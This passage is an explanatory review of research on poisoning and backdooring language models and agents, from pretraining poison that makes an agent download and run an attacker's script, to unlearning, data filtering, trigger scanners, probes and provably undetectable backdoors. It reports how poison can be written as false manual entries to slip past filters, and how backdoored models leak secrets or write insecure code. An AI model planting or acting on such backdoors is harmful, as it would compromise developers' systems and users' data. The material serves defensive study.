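In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in models, including some that made a model write code with security holes, and tested whether ordinary safety training removed them. Huang, Puri and colleagues report in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) that some of the behaviour survived supervised tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs chosen to provoke the behaviour. Adversarial training may even have taught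 the models to recognise the trigger better. Zhan and colleagues report that in one set-up the model inserted security holes slightly more often after reinforcement learning, which could have been noise or a sign that it had become more capable.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, point out that Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors after pretraining, by tuning on large amounts of malicious data, and that few real attackers would have the access to do this. The Hubinger result shows that safety training may not remove such a backdoor once a model has it, but not that someone could plant one by posting web pages.

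Zhang and colleagues tried planting four behaviours by poisoning the pretraining data. They trained models with about 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% was poison written as sample chats. They then tuned the models on clean examples of helpful and safe answers, followed by clean preference data.

| Planted behaviour | Trigger | Result after clean tuning and preference training |
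|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Gibberish in up to 100% of answers when the trigger was present |
| Repeating the prompt, which may be confidential | Yes | Models above 1 billion parameters leaked more than clean models did under a hand-written attack |
| Preferring a chosen product or a false fact | No | A consistent shift towards the attacker's choice |
| Answering harmful requests | Yes | No consistent rise in unsafe answers |

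Three of the four behaviours survived, and the gibberish backdoor survived even when poison made up only 0.001% of the tokens. However, Zhang and colleagues counted a behaviour as persistent if the tuned model differed measurably from an unpoisoned one. For most of the attacks they had no score from before tuning, because a pretrained model can't yet hold a conversation. So the results don't show how much of the poison's effect the clean training removed.

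They suggest that the harmful-request backdoor may have failed because their models were too weak to learn it. With the trigger present, the models often produced broken text instead of a harmful answer. The formula for a clean update suggests another explanation. Safety training pairs refusals with many harmful requests that look just like the poisoned ones apart from the trigger, so the clean gradient directly counteracts the backdoor. Ordinary tuning data contains nothing that would similarly train the model out of producing gibberish after a rare string. This explanation is incomplete, since some of Hubinger and colleagues' backdoors also survived safety training, although the researchers had used far more malicious data to plant them.

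Other backdoors have disappeared almost completely. Souly and colleagues found that simulated safety training cut the success rate of one backdoor in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model to nearly 0%. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports that tuning on clean data cut the success rate of simple backdoors to 0% in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and below 5% in a small Llama model. Backdoors survived when the researchers had optimised the triggers to agree with clean training.

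### From poisoned web text to a finished agent

In October 2026, Hu and colleagues measured how well their agents' backdoors survived each stage of training. In the main runs, they pretrained Qwen3 models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens of web text containing 0.1% poison. All later training data was clean. Supervised tuning used about 135,000 examples, half of them about command-line work, plus 15,000 safety examples. Preference training used 9,369 pairs of answers about safety, and reinforcement learning used 200 command-line tasks.

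The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and executes it. The attacker could then change the script at any time without modifying the model.

One of the two triggers was a file path containing a particular company's name. Such a path can appear in a user's own request, so the attacker doesn't have to insert anything once the agent is in use. The other trigger was a string of unusual punctuation, which the attacker would have to put somewhere the agent would read, such as a web page.

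The table gives averages over three training runs. Every column except the last shows the share of prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts contained the attacker's command. The last column shows the share of all attempts that contained it.

| Trigger and model size | After pretraining | After supervised tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning | Single attempts at the end |
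|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path, 0.6 billion | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| File path, 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| File path, 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string, 0.6 billion | 0.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Rare string, 1.7 billion | 1.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Rare string, 4 billion | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

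The figures after pretraining are low because the models had not yet learned the chat format in which the agents work. Supervised tuning taught them that format and how to write commands. The backdoor then appeared, because the clean data had not removed it and had supplied a skill it needed. The two later stages changed the figures little, apart from a modest fall for the rare string after reinforcement learning.

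### Reading the best-of-32 figures

Hu and colleagues justify counting the best of 32 attempts on the ground that an agent will meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable for a widely used agent, but it makes a weak backdoor look strong. If each attempt has an independent chance p of producing the command, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^32

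so a 2% chance per attempt becomes about 48%. The single-attempt figure is a better guide to what happens when one user makes one request. For the largest model it was 50.9% with the file path, ranging from 37.2% to 61.8% across the three runs.

Some prompts were also much riskier than others. With the rare string, 1.8% of the largest model's attempts succeeded. If every prompt had carried the same risk, about 44% of prompts would have produced the command at least once in 32 attempts, but only 10.5% did. A developer who tested the right trigger on only a few prompts could still miss the backdoor.

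The poison clearly caused the behaviour, because models trained without it never produced the command. After the clean tuning, the poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06% of attempts without the trigger, and they did about as well as clean models on ordinary tests. The file-path trigger also worked on paths that were not in the poison. After supervised tuning, the largest model produced the command on 92.0% of prompts with new paths and 92.2% of prompts with paths from the poison.

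There is much less evidence at very low doses. With poison at 0.0005% of tokens, the largest model's 1.4% success rate represents 14 of 1,000 prompts in a single training run. No prompt produced the command without the trigger, but even with it only 0.07% of individual attempts succeeded. The best-of-32 rate had been 0.6% after supervised tuning and 0.3% after preference training, so the final rise to 1.4% could easily be noise. The run shows that a trace of the backdoor can survive, but it is a poor basis for estimating the risk.

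### Stated rules and sample dialogues

The results above come from poisoned documents that stated a rule. The documents looked like manuals, forum answers or notes on software changes, and mentioned in passing that the trigger calls for the attacker's command. Hu and colleagues also tried sample dialogues, in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. The dialogues were much less effective. In the largest model, their final best-of-32 rate was 3.2% with the file path and 0.0% with the rare string, compared with 92.7% and 10.5% for stated rules.

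Hu and colleagues suggest that dialogues teach a pattern of response, which clean chats can overwrite, while stated rules teach something closer to a fact. Clean tuning teaches the agent how to use commands but doesn't contradict that fact, so the agent can still act on it in a chat format that was absent from the poisoned data.

This is plausible and fits the mechanism, but the experiments didn't test it directly. The dialogues used 32 public chat formats and deliberately excluded the one the finished agents would use. Perhaps the models learned the backdoor well in those formats and it never carried over to the new one. Almost none of the dialogue-trained models showed any sign of the backdoor even right after pretraining, before any tuning, so it isn't clear that tuning erased anything. Testing the pretrained models in one of the poison's own chat formats would help settle this. The stated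 rules also came in 50 writing styles and the dialogues in only 20, so variety may explain part of the gap.

Sample dialogues can also be effective. The gibberish backdoor that Zhang and colleagues planted survived almost perfectly, even though they also used chat formats that the developer wouldn't use. Writing gibberish after a trigger may transfer between formats more easily than writing an exact command within a working agent.

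Stated rules are harder for developers to filter out than the dialogues. A filter that rejects documents formatted as chats would remove the dialogues but miss a false entry in a software manual.

### When larger models keep less

The brand preferences that Graf and colleagues planted faded more in larger models, whereas Hu and colleagues' backdoors grew stronger with model size. The table shows how many percentage points poison at 0.1% of tokens added to each model's preference, compared with a clean model of the same size.

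| Parameters | Shift before tuning | Shift after tuning | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

The test was small, so the difference between 4% and 14% means little. The overall decline is more convincing because it also appeared when Graf and colleagues wrote the poison as questions and answers or as plain text.

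The choice of measure can't explain the disagreement. Counting the best of 32 attempts inflates weak effects, but Hu and colleagues' single-attempt figures also rise with size, from 0.7% to 50.9% with the file path.

Dilution also doesn't explain why Graf and colleagues' largest model kept less of the poison's effect than their smallest. They trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter and kept the poison rate fixed, so the largest model's training data contained about 20 times as much poison.

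A better explanation is that the two studies measured different things. Graf and colleagues could compare each model before and after tuning, so their percentages describe how much of the poisoned behavior survived. Hu and colleagues had no meaningful score from before supervised tuning, so their final rates combine how well a model learned the rule with how much of it the model kept. A larger model could lose more of what it had learned and still end with a higher rate. Their data can show losses only in the last two stages. With the file path, the final rate was 92% of its level after supervised tuning in the smallest model, 93% in the middle one and 101% in the largest. These figures give no sign that larger models lose more, but they don't cover supervised tuning, the only stage that Graf and colleagues studied.

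It probably also matters that the brand preference has no trigger. Ordinary chat examples include requests for advice and comparisons, and learning to answer those in a balanced way could weaken the preference. Hu and colleagues' clean data, by contrast, almost never included their backdoor triggers. If larger models also learn the style of the tuning data more thoroughly, they would lose more of a preference without losing more of a backdoor. Nobody has tested this by planting a preference and a backdoor in the same models.

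The model sizes in the two studies also barely overlap, since Graf and colleagues stopped at 1.3 billion parameters and Hu and colleagues started at 0.6 billion. Both ranges are far below the largest commercial models, so extending either trend to them would be a guess.

### Copies, tuned descendants and students

An exact copy of a poisoned model has the same weights and therefore the same backdoor. If a developer withdraws a model after finding poison, anyone who downloaded it earlier still has the poisoned version.

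The evidence on poisoned models that someone has tuned further is good but mixed. Zhan and colleagues planted a backdoor in coding models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters, then tuned them as a developer unaware of the backdoor would. The backdoor made the models send a file of passwords and keys to the attacker when a piece of code contained a trigger comment. After 3,000 updates on clean examples, attack success fell from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7%, respectively. After subsequent reinforcement learning on coding tasks, it was 7%, 20% and 8%.

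The small effect of reinforcement learning is expected, because it adjusts a model according to the scores of the model's own attempts. On tasks without the trigger, the model never tries to send the file, so there is no such attempt to penalise. In one variation, with the trigger placed as early as possible, the attack's success rate in the largest model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. But each test had only 100 cases, so this could be chance.

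The largest model is also a doubtful example of a hidden backdoor, because a developer who ran even a basic test would probably have rejected it. It solved 33.7% of a standard set of coding tasks before the poisoning and only 6.7% afterwards.

An attacker can train a model in advance to help its backdoor survive later tuning. Zhan and colleagues trained the poisoned models further to strengthen the backdoor and align its gradient with that of clean coding examples. They needed to know the developer's type of task and agent software, but not the actual tuning data. The attack on the 7-billion-parameter model then succeeded 74% of the time after clean tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning. This goes beyond data poisoning because the attacker supplies a finished model, but it shows that survival rates for simple backdoors may understate what a determined attacker could achieve.

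A student model learns from another model's output and inherits none of its weights, so it can learn a backdoor only if the backdoor shows up in its training data. If a poisoned teacher answers a million ordinary prompts, probably none of them will contain a rare trigger, so none of the answers will contain the attacker's response. But a skew appears whenever its subject comes up, so it can pass to a student, as Yan and colleagues' slanted answers did. Subliminal learning may be an exception to the rule that the data must show the behaviour, though mainly between models that started out the same.

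There is little evidence on backdoors in student models. Huang and colleagues describe work by Boisvert and colleagues in which an attacker poisoned the material that a teacher agent saw while producing training examples, and the student learned a backdoor that leaked data. This shows that poison can travel through a teacher's output. But because the attacker tampered with what the teacher read, it leaves open whether a teacher with a hidden backdoor passes it on through ordinary, trigger-free work.

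### Unlearning as a remedy

Machine unlearning methods are meant to remove the influence of chosen examples from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. *Delta-Influence* (2024) gives the usual ideal, a model equivalent to one trained without those examples. Retraining a large language model is extremely expensive, so a close approximation would be valuable.

Even perfect retraining can fail if the developer hasn't found all the poison. Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, contrast this with unlearning for privacy, where the developer knows exactly which records to remove. Suppose an attacker planted 1,000 documents and the developer finds 70% of them. The remaining 300 are more than the 250 that were enough for Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor, so the retrained model could learn the backdoor again. Schoepf and Foster designed a method that works from a partial list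 of the poisoned data. It reduced the average accuracy loss from unlearning to 1.41%, compared with 5.68% for an earlier method.

Even a complete list of the poisoned examples doesn't guarantee that unlearning will work. *MUBox* (2025) tests unlearning methods on image classifiers whose owners have already identified the poisoned images. The results varied greatly with the type of attack and its setting. For example, one method preserved the model's ordinary accuracy when unlearning 2,500 mislabelled images but not when unlearning 5,000.

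Researchers have recently tried to remove backdoors from language models when the developer can't identify them. Bouger and colleagues found that training a model to ignore one known trigger sometimes disabled others. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the backdoor that made it switch to German also removed the one that made it switch to French. This transfer depended on whether the two removals changed the model's internal activity in similar ways. Backdoors that made the model repeat a fixed sentence mostly survived the removal of other kinds.

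This suggests that a developer could plant a harmless backdoor and then remove it, in the hope of also removing an attacker's. But all the triggers in the experiment were sequences of three odd words, and Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the models may partly have learned to ignore that form of trigger. The method might be much less effective if the attacker's trigger were an ordinary file path.

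Huang and colleagues tried the same idea on an 8-billion-parameter agent, with triggers that included place names, network addresses and languages. Planting the second backdoor erased the first in about 56% of cases. In some of the others, the attacker's trigger set off the developer's planted action instead. Training the agent to ignore the second trigger then removed most of what was left, and the first backdoor's success rate fell below 5% in 35 of 40 runs.

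An attacker can make backdoors harder to remove by planting several at once. When a model had two to four backdoors, planting a new one erased only about 36% of them. Removing a backdoor the developer already knew about cleared the others in 52 of 60 cases.

Training that removes the harmful action may also leave the model able to recognise the trigger. In one version of the training, Huang and colleagues taught the agent to acknowledge the second trigger and refuse to act on it. The agent stopped taking the harmful action but still recognised the trigger every time. They also found traces of the attacker's original trigger in the internal activity of another model that behaved normally after the repair.

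Such traces raise the worry that further tuning could bring the behaviour back. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested a related possibility in models whose pretraining text had affected how closely they later behaved as developers want. No hidden misalignment resurfaced after further tuning on harmless multiple-choice questions and Python code, and the models remained about as misaligned as they had been at the end of post-training. But the experiment concerned general tendencies, and a backdoor that a developer had unlearned might behave differently.

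## Preventing, detecting and removing poison

Removing the effects of poison from a trained model is expensive, and unlearning methods often leave some of the effects behind, so developers have good reason to stop poison before training starts.

### Controlling and filtering the data

A provenance record shows where each document came from, when the developer collected it and what anyone did to it afterwards. If a source turns out to be malicious, the developer can drop everything from it and identify which models have already trained on its data. But the record doesn't show whether the text is harmless, because an attacker can plant a comment on a respectable website.

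Hash checks stop someone who buys an expired domain and swaps the pictures, but not someone who poisoned the pictures before the dataset's makers found them. Access limits protect stored data. For example, requiring a second employee to approve each change makes it harder for one dishonest employee to alter the data unnoticed. Access limits do nothing about poison in text from the open web.

Deduplication removes copies and near-copies. If an attacker publishes a false claim in thousands of identical articles, the model trains on only one of them. The attacker can get around this by using a language model to word each article differently.

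A quality filter scores each document and discards those with low scores. Suppose an attacker plants 250 documents in a collection of 260 million, and the filter catches 99% of poison while wrongly removing 0.1% of clean text. Then

poisoned documents left = 250 × 0.01 = 2.5

clean documents lost = 260 million × 0.001 = 260,000

Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor failed with 100 documents, so two or three would very probably have no effect. The lost text is a thousandth of the collection, and the developer would hardly miss it unless most of it came from one language or subject.

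The same filter's low precision does little harm when the aim is to clean the data, but it makes an attack hard to identify. The filter flags about 260,250 documents, of which about 248, or one in 1,050, are poisoned. A reviewer who spent a minute on each would need more than two years of full-time work to read them all.

The weakest assumption in this example is the 99% catch rate. Developers can measure that rate only on kinds of poison they already know about. A filter built to find random characters might catch 99% of gibberish pages and none of Hu and colleagues' false manual entries. If the attacker's 250 documents were half of each kind, about 126 would get through. Knowing what poison looks like is harder than building an accurate filter for a known kind.

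### Rewriting the data

Rewriting partly avoids this problem, because the developer rewrites every example without having to decide which ones are poisoned. In May 2026, Halloran and Bhatt tested a method they call open-book benign rewriting on tuning data. For each training example, a program finds the most similar examples in a collection of harmless ones and gives them to a language model, with instructions to rewrite the training example so that it is safe. The developer then uses the rewritten examples for tuning. "Closed-book" rewriting leaves out the harmless examples.

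Halloran and Bhatt prove that, under their assumptions, adding the harmless examples always makes a harmless result more likely. The theorem does not quantify the improvement, and it depends on the reference collection being clean.

They tested five kinds of backdoor in four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Each backdoor was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. The table compares some of the defences they tried. CROW adds a penalty during tuning that encourages consistent internal activity from layer to layer. CleanGen checks each token as the model writes its answer and replaces suspicious ones. The running times are for one attack on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

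| Defence | When it acts | Average attack success rate | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 74.6% | |
| Open-book rewriting | Before tuning | 30.7% | 38% |
| Closed-book rewriting | Before tuning | 40.2% | 14% |
| Paraphrasing | Before tuning | 41.0% | 37% |
| CROW | During tuning | 68.6% | 96% |
| CleanGen | While the model answers | 49.0% | 619% |
| Storing weights less precisely | After tuning | 71.5% | None |

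Halloran and Bhatt say their method, open-book rewriting, improves on the best earlier defences by 51%. That figure is the average relative improvement over four defences, some of which barely worked. Compared with CleanGen, the best of the four, open-book rewriting lowered the attack success rate by 37%, from 49.0% to 30.7%. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, CleanGen did slightly better, at 14.7% against 16.5%.

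Rewriting would probably add proportionally more running time in pretraining. In the timed experiment, rewriting took about one minute and training about five, but training made five passes over the data. With a single pass, training would have taken about as long as rewriting.

The method also helped against poison without a trigger. Halloran and Bhatt tuned the models on 5,000 examples, 2% of them harmful. Without a defence, the tuned models complied with 57% to 76% of harmful test requests. Open-book rewriting reduced this to between 26% and 35%. Even with this defence, however, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model complied with 33.4% of the requests, up from 2.1% before tuning. In a separate test on ordinary tuning data, rewriting did not lower any model's average score across seven standard benchmarks.

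These results are the strongest in the comparison, but the backdoors still work nearly a third of the time. All the attacks aimed to make the trained model comply with harmful requests, which a rewriting model can recognise. A slanted opinion is harder to remove because a faithful rewriter preserves the meaning. About two-thirds of the brand claims that Graf and colleagues planted survived rewriting. The rewriting model and the reference collection are also new targets for attackers, since poison in either could affect every example.

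### Outliers and robust losses

A model's own features may help expose poison in its training set. Tran and colleagues' 2018 work on removing suspicious examples, cited in a survey of multimodal models by Li and colleagues, uses a method known as spectral signatures. The developer trains a model on the suspect data and takes the features it computes for every example in a class. The developer then finds the direction in which those features vary most, removes the examples that lie furthest out in that direction, and trains again.

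This works because a group of similar outliers stretches the data along one line. If the clean features have a spread of s, and a share e of the examples lies a distance D away from them, the variance along that line is

s² + e(1 − e)D²

If the poisoned examples make up 5% of the data and their mean lies 10 standard deviations from the clean mean, the variance in that direction is 5.75, compared with 1 in every other direction, so the poison is easy to find. If they make up 0.01%, the variance is only 1.01. If 250 documents among 260 million are poisoned, they would have to lie about 1,000 standard deviations away just to double the variance.

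The signature depends on the poison's share of the data, but some backdoors need only a small number of examples. Searching within one class helps because the poison's share is larger there, as with the sunglasses pictures in Chen and colleagues' attack. Pretraining text can't be divided this way because it has no class labels.

Robust losses limit how far any one example can move the weights. They work well against extreme values, as the median did in the toy spam filter, but against a backdoor they mostly increase the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs. In the simple filter with the trigger "blue heron", capping what one message can add to the phrase's weight at 0.05 instead of 0.1 raises the number of poisoned messages needed from about 50 to 80, and clean data still doesn't bring the weight back down.

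Another approach is to ignore the examples that the model fits worst. These would often include mislabelled spam, but also rare kinds of genuine message, and the model may fit a clean-label example well. CROW, the more recent defence for language models, had little effect on average, and on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 the attack success rate rose from 68.7% to 76.1%.

### Voting among separately trained models

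Voting gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on recognising poison. In a 2021 version by Levine and Feizi, cited in Li and colleagues' survey, the developer divides the data into parts that don't overlap, trains a separate model on each, and uses the answer that most models give.

Suppose 100 models vote 70 to 30 that a message is spam. An added document goes into only one part, so it affects only one model and can change at most one vote. After 20 changed votes the result is a tie, and after 21 it is reversed. The attacker therefore needs at least about 20 poisoned documents, however cleverly they write them. In general, if the winning answer has A votes and the runner-up has B, the number of documents needed to force a tie is at least

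(A − B) / 2

The winning margin must be more than 500 votes to withstand 250 poisoned documents. Even if every model agrees, that takes at least 501 models, where 250 changed votes would leave a majority of 251 to 250. If the models typically split 70 to 30, the margin is only 40% of the votes, so the developer needs more than 1,250 models.

Each of those models learns from very little data. Dividing 260 billion tokens among 501 models gives each about 519 million. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, 500 times smaller than the 13-billion-parameter model that the whole dataset would support. The developer would also have to run all 501 models for every answer. Voting is practical for small classifiers, but using it for a large language model would sacrifice most of what makes the model useful.

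The guarantee is also harder to apply to free text, because two models rarely write the same paragraph. They can vote on each token, but then a few changed votes early on may lead to a completely different answer. The models must not be built from the same pretrained model, since poison in it could change all the votes.

However, the guarantee assumes that one poisoned document is always enough to corrupt a model. That is very pessimistic for a backdoor like the gibberish one tested by Souly and colleagues, where 100 documents failed at every model size. If each model in a 70-to-30 vote needed more than 100 poisoned documents, changing 20 votes would take over 2,000. But nobody has proved such a minimum for language models, so a developer couldn't promise it.

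### Scanning a finished model for its trigger

Someone who downloads a model usually can't see its training data, but they can search the model for a trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner based on three patterns in backdoored models:

- A trigger draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes its answer much less random.
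- Backdoored models tend to reproduce their poisoned training examples when someone prompts them with the special markers of their chat format.
- Part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor.

The scanner gets the model to produce memorised text, picks out suspicious strings and tests how strongly each one produces the expected effects. It then returns a ranked list of possible triggers. The user doesn't need to know what the backdoor does, and the scanner doesn't train the model further.

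Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. For backdoors that always produce the same response, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models (87.8%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. In a test of only 13 clean models, a scanner that wrongly flags one in five would still raise no false alarms about 5% of the time.

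The scanner did less well when the backdoor made models write insecure code, which can take many forms. It found a working trigger in most of the six models tested. Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner may miss other kinds of backdoor and recommends using it alongside other defences. The scanner can't check a model that is available only through a company's online service.

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) note that the scanner's underlying method assumes a fixed phrase at the start of the prompt. They built a broader test with about 800 backdoored models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. In this test, the defender has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, such as answering harmful requests, but has no training data and no clean model for comparison.

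The most successful method for finding the trigger added each of about 24,000 candidate tokens to about 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by how often the bad behaviour followed. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. Three methods that used gradients to search for the trigger never found it, and instead found strings that made the model misbehave for other reasons.

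But Hughes and colleagues put the real trigger into the list of candidates and inserted every candidate in the position where the trigger had appeared in training. The test measures whether a defender would recognise the trigger after trying it, which is easier than finding it. A defender could try every token in a vocabulary of 100,000, but there are 10 billion possible pairs of tokens. Most of the models had also trained on data that was 10% poison, so their backdoors may have been easier to notice than backdoors planted through a few web pages.

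False alarms were another problem. In one safety classifier built on Qwen3-4B, 97% of random tokens made the model call a harmful request safe, so a high success rate did not show that a string was the real trigger. Hughes and colleagues reduced false alarms by also estimating how closely an input is tied to the weights that control the behaviour. Real triggers usually weakened this link more than other strings did. A model that so many random strings can fool is suspicious even if the defender never finds the trigger.

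A search can sometimes find phrases related to a trigger without finding the trigger itself, which would still give an investigator a useful clue. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose trigger was the word "deployment" in capitals between two vertical bars. The method ranked phrases about deployment first, but none of them set off the backdoor. This doesn't contradict Microsoft's finding about partial triggers, because Microsoft used fragments of the exact string, while these phrases were related only in meaning.

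### Monitoring and repairing the model

A probe is a small classifier that checks a model's internal activity, instead of its prompts, for signs of a backdoor while the model runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that probes on sleeper-agent models could tell when the model was about to misbehave with an AUROC above 99%, which means a probe had a better than 99% chance of ranking a random bad case above a random ordinary one. Some of the probes worked without any examples of the trigger.

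Halloran and Bhatt cite later work in which this kind of detection was brittle and depended heavily on the poison rate. False alarms are also a problem when triggers are rare. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger and a probe wrongly flags 1% of the others, there are about 10,000 false alarms for every real one. A probe could still be useful if an alarm only made the system ask a human before an agent ran a command.

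Detecting the trigger inside a model doesn't necessarily show how to disable it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters whose triggers made them switch to French or German. It broke the models' internal activity into separate features and found some that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly. Those features didn't always control the switch in language, but turning off certain other features suppressed the switch.

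Hughes and colleagues tried a cruder repair, deleting parts of the model. Removing half of the attention heads cut the success rate of backdoors against refusals from about 21% to 10%, but the model kept only about three-quarters of its score on a general knowledge test. The repair could also make the planted behaviour worse. For backdoors that made the model's tone negative, removing 90% of various parts raised the success rate from 46% to between 61% and 81%, while the knowledge score fell to the level of guessing.

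Tuning on clean data often leaves a backdoor working. Targeted latent adversarial training is more promising. The developer disturbs the model's internal activity in ways that encourage bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well anyway. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that this method improved backdoor removal in the tested models without requiring knowledge of the trigger, but it doesn't claim that the method always works.

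Provenance records can sometimes reduce the amount of retraining needed to remove poison. If the poison entered during tuning, the developer can go back to the pretrained model and repeat only the later stages. Going back to an earlier checkpoint helps much less when the pretraining data is poisoned. If 250 poisoned documents appear at random times in pretraining, the first appears, on average, after only 0.4% of the run, so there is hardly any clean training to keep.

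Combining defences is sensible, but the combination can still leave gaps. In their survey of fine-tuning, Li and colleagues found that a defence designed for one phase of tuning rarely worked against attacks from another phase.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

All the detection methods so far look for a difference between a backdoored model and a clean one. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that in some cases no efficient test can find such a difference.

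They consider a classifier with two possible answers, which they write as +1 and −1. Honest training produces a classifier h. The attacker's training produces a classifier h′ and a secret key k. With the key, the attacker can turn any input x into a slightly different input x′ such that

h′(x′) = −h′(x)

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can distinguish h′ from h. A bank that bought such a model to assess loans could test it thoroughly without finding the backdoor, while the attacker sold applicants the small changes that would get their loans approved.

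One construction works with any classifier and uses digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but others can check. The attacker adds a hidden check to the model that reverses its answer when the input contains a valid signature. Someone who can only send the model inputs would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the altered and original models differ. But someone who inspected the weights might notice the check.

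The other construction withstands inspection of the weights and training data. It applies to a training method called random Fourier features, in which the program first draws random features and then learns how much weight to give each. The attacker follows the method faithfully on the honest data but replaces the random draws with ones that only look random. Telling these from truly random draws would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe cannot feasibly be solved. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for simple neural networks with one hidden layer.

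*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, July 2026) extended the idea to a large class of deeper networks. In its construction, models with and without the backdoor are so close statistically that even a tester with unlimited computing power would gain almost nothing from examining the weights.

These theorems assume a dishonest trainer who controls the training process or builds the model, which someone who plants web pages can't do. Goldwasser and colleagues remark that backdoors from poisoned data would probably be detectable, because of spectral defences. That reason is weak when poison is a tiny share of the data, since the variance it adds may be too small to notice.

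*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* has a better argument. Suppose an attacker plants a backdoor by training a model on m examples, labelled by whether they contain the trigger. If the backdoor works on new inputs, the model has learned the rule for recognising the trigger. A defender with m labelled examples of the same kind can run the same training and learn the rule too. So poisoning can't plant a rule that is easy for a model to learn from those examples but infeasible for a defender.

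In one experiment, the trigger was a list of 16 numbers with a large number in one secret position. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attackers' models recognised the trigger with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' models with 85% to 93%. When the trigger instead depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers, both sides' models did no better than guessing.

This result assumes that the defender already has representative examples of the trigger, and getting them is usually the hardest part. It also doesn't cover poisoned inputs that the attacker has optimised using a secret key. In another experiment, the defenders had to find likely triggers with an existing search method. This worked fairly well when up to eight strings had to appear together, but not reliably with nine or ten.

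### Removing a backdoor without finding it

It may be possible to remove a backdoor even if nobody can detect it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them.

For example, suppose the correct answer is always proportional to a single input number, so the answer for 50 equals the answer for 20 plus the answer for 30. The attacker has made the model give a wrong answer for 50, but it is correct on 99% of ordinary inputs. The user splits 50 at random into two ordinary-looking numbers, asks the model about each and adds the answers, so the model never receives the input that the attacker chose. Both answers are correct at least 98% of the time. By repeating this with different splits and taking the median, the user almost certainly gets the right answer.

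Goldwasser and colleagues prove versions of this for tasks where the correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial function, and for a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees. They make no assumptions about the model's internal workings, so the method works even against undetectable backdoors. But the task must have a suitable structure, and there is no known way to split a request for a poem or a computer program into random requests whose answers can be combined into the right one.

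Adding random noise to the input is easier, and the 2022 paper analyses a version of this defence. It works only if the user knows roughly how much the attacker changes the input. An attacker who knows how much noise the user adds can prepare a backdoor that survives it.

### Does the defender have the advantage?

Anthropic argues that poisoning is "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the poisoned examples before the defender inspects the data and the trained model. This reasoning is sound up to a point. Unlike someone trying to fool a finished model, who can change their input after each failure, someone who poisoned a dataset can't change the copy the developer has saved. The developer can keep scanning that copy with better tools. Anthropic uses this argument to justify publishing its results, since they give developers a reason to look for poison.

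However, moving second helps the developer only if they look for the right kind of poison. An attacker can study published filters and test documents against them before planting any, then try again with the next crawl of the web. The developer has to choose a filter before training without knowing what the attacker has planted, so in practice both sides commit with limited knowledge.

Releasing the model gives the attacker an advantage, because cleaning the dataset afterwards doesn't repair the copies people have already downloaded. An attacker who has planted a backdoor can also wait until all the tests are over before using the trigger.

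These defences therefore mainly help developers who keep their data, record where it came from and can afford to retrain. Someone who downloads a finished model lacks all three and has to rely on scanners that work best on simple backdoors. If the person who trained the model was dishonest, it may contain a backdoor that no efficient test could find.

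## How Google's SAIF describes data poisoning and related risks

A company that downloads a finished model can't filter the training data as the company that trained it can. Security frameworks try to settle which organisation should take which precautions. Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF) is one such framework, and offers voluntary guidance for people who build or use AI systems. Google first shared it in 2023, according to *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations* (Adkins and Venables, 2024), the announcement that launched the industry group that has since taken over part of the framework.

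SAIF covers 15 risks, by the count of Curry and Beanish, in *Implementing Secure AI Framework Controls in Google Cloud*, a guide for Google's customers. The SAIF Risk Map is a diagram of the parts of an AI system that shows where each risk occurs. Google's *SAIF risk map components* divides the diagram into four areas:

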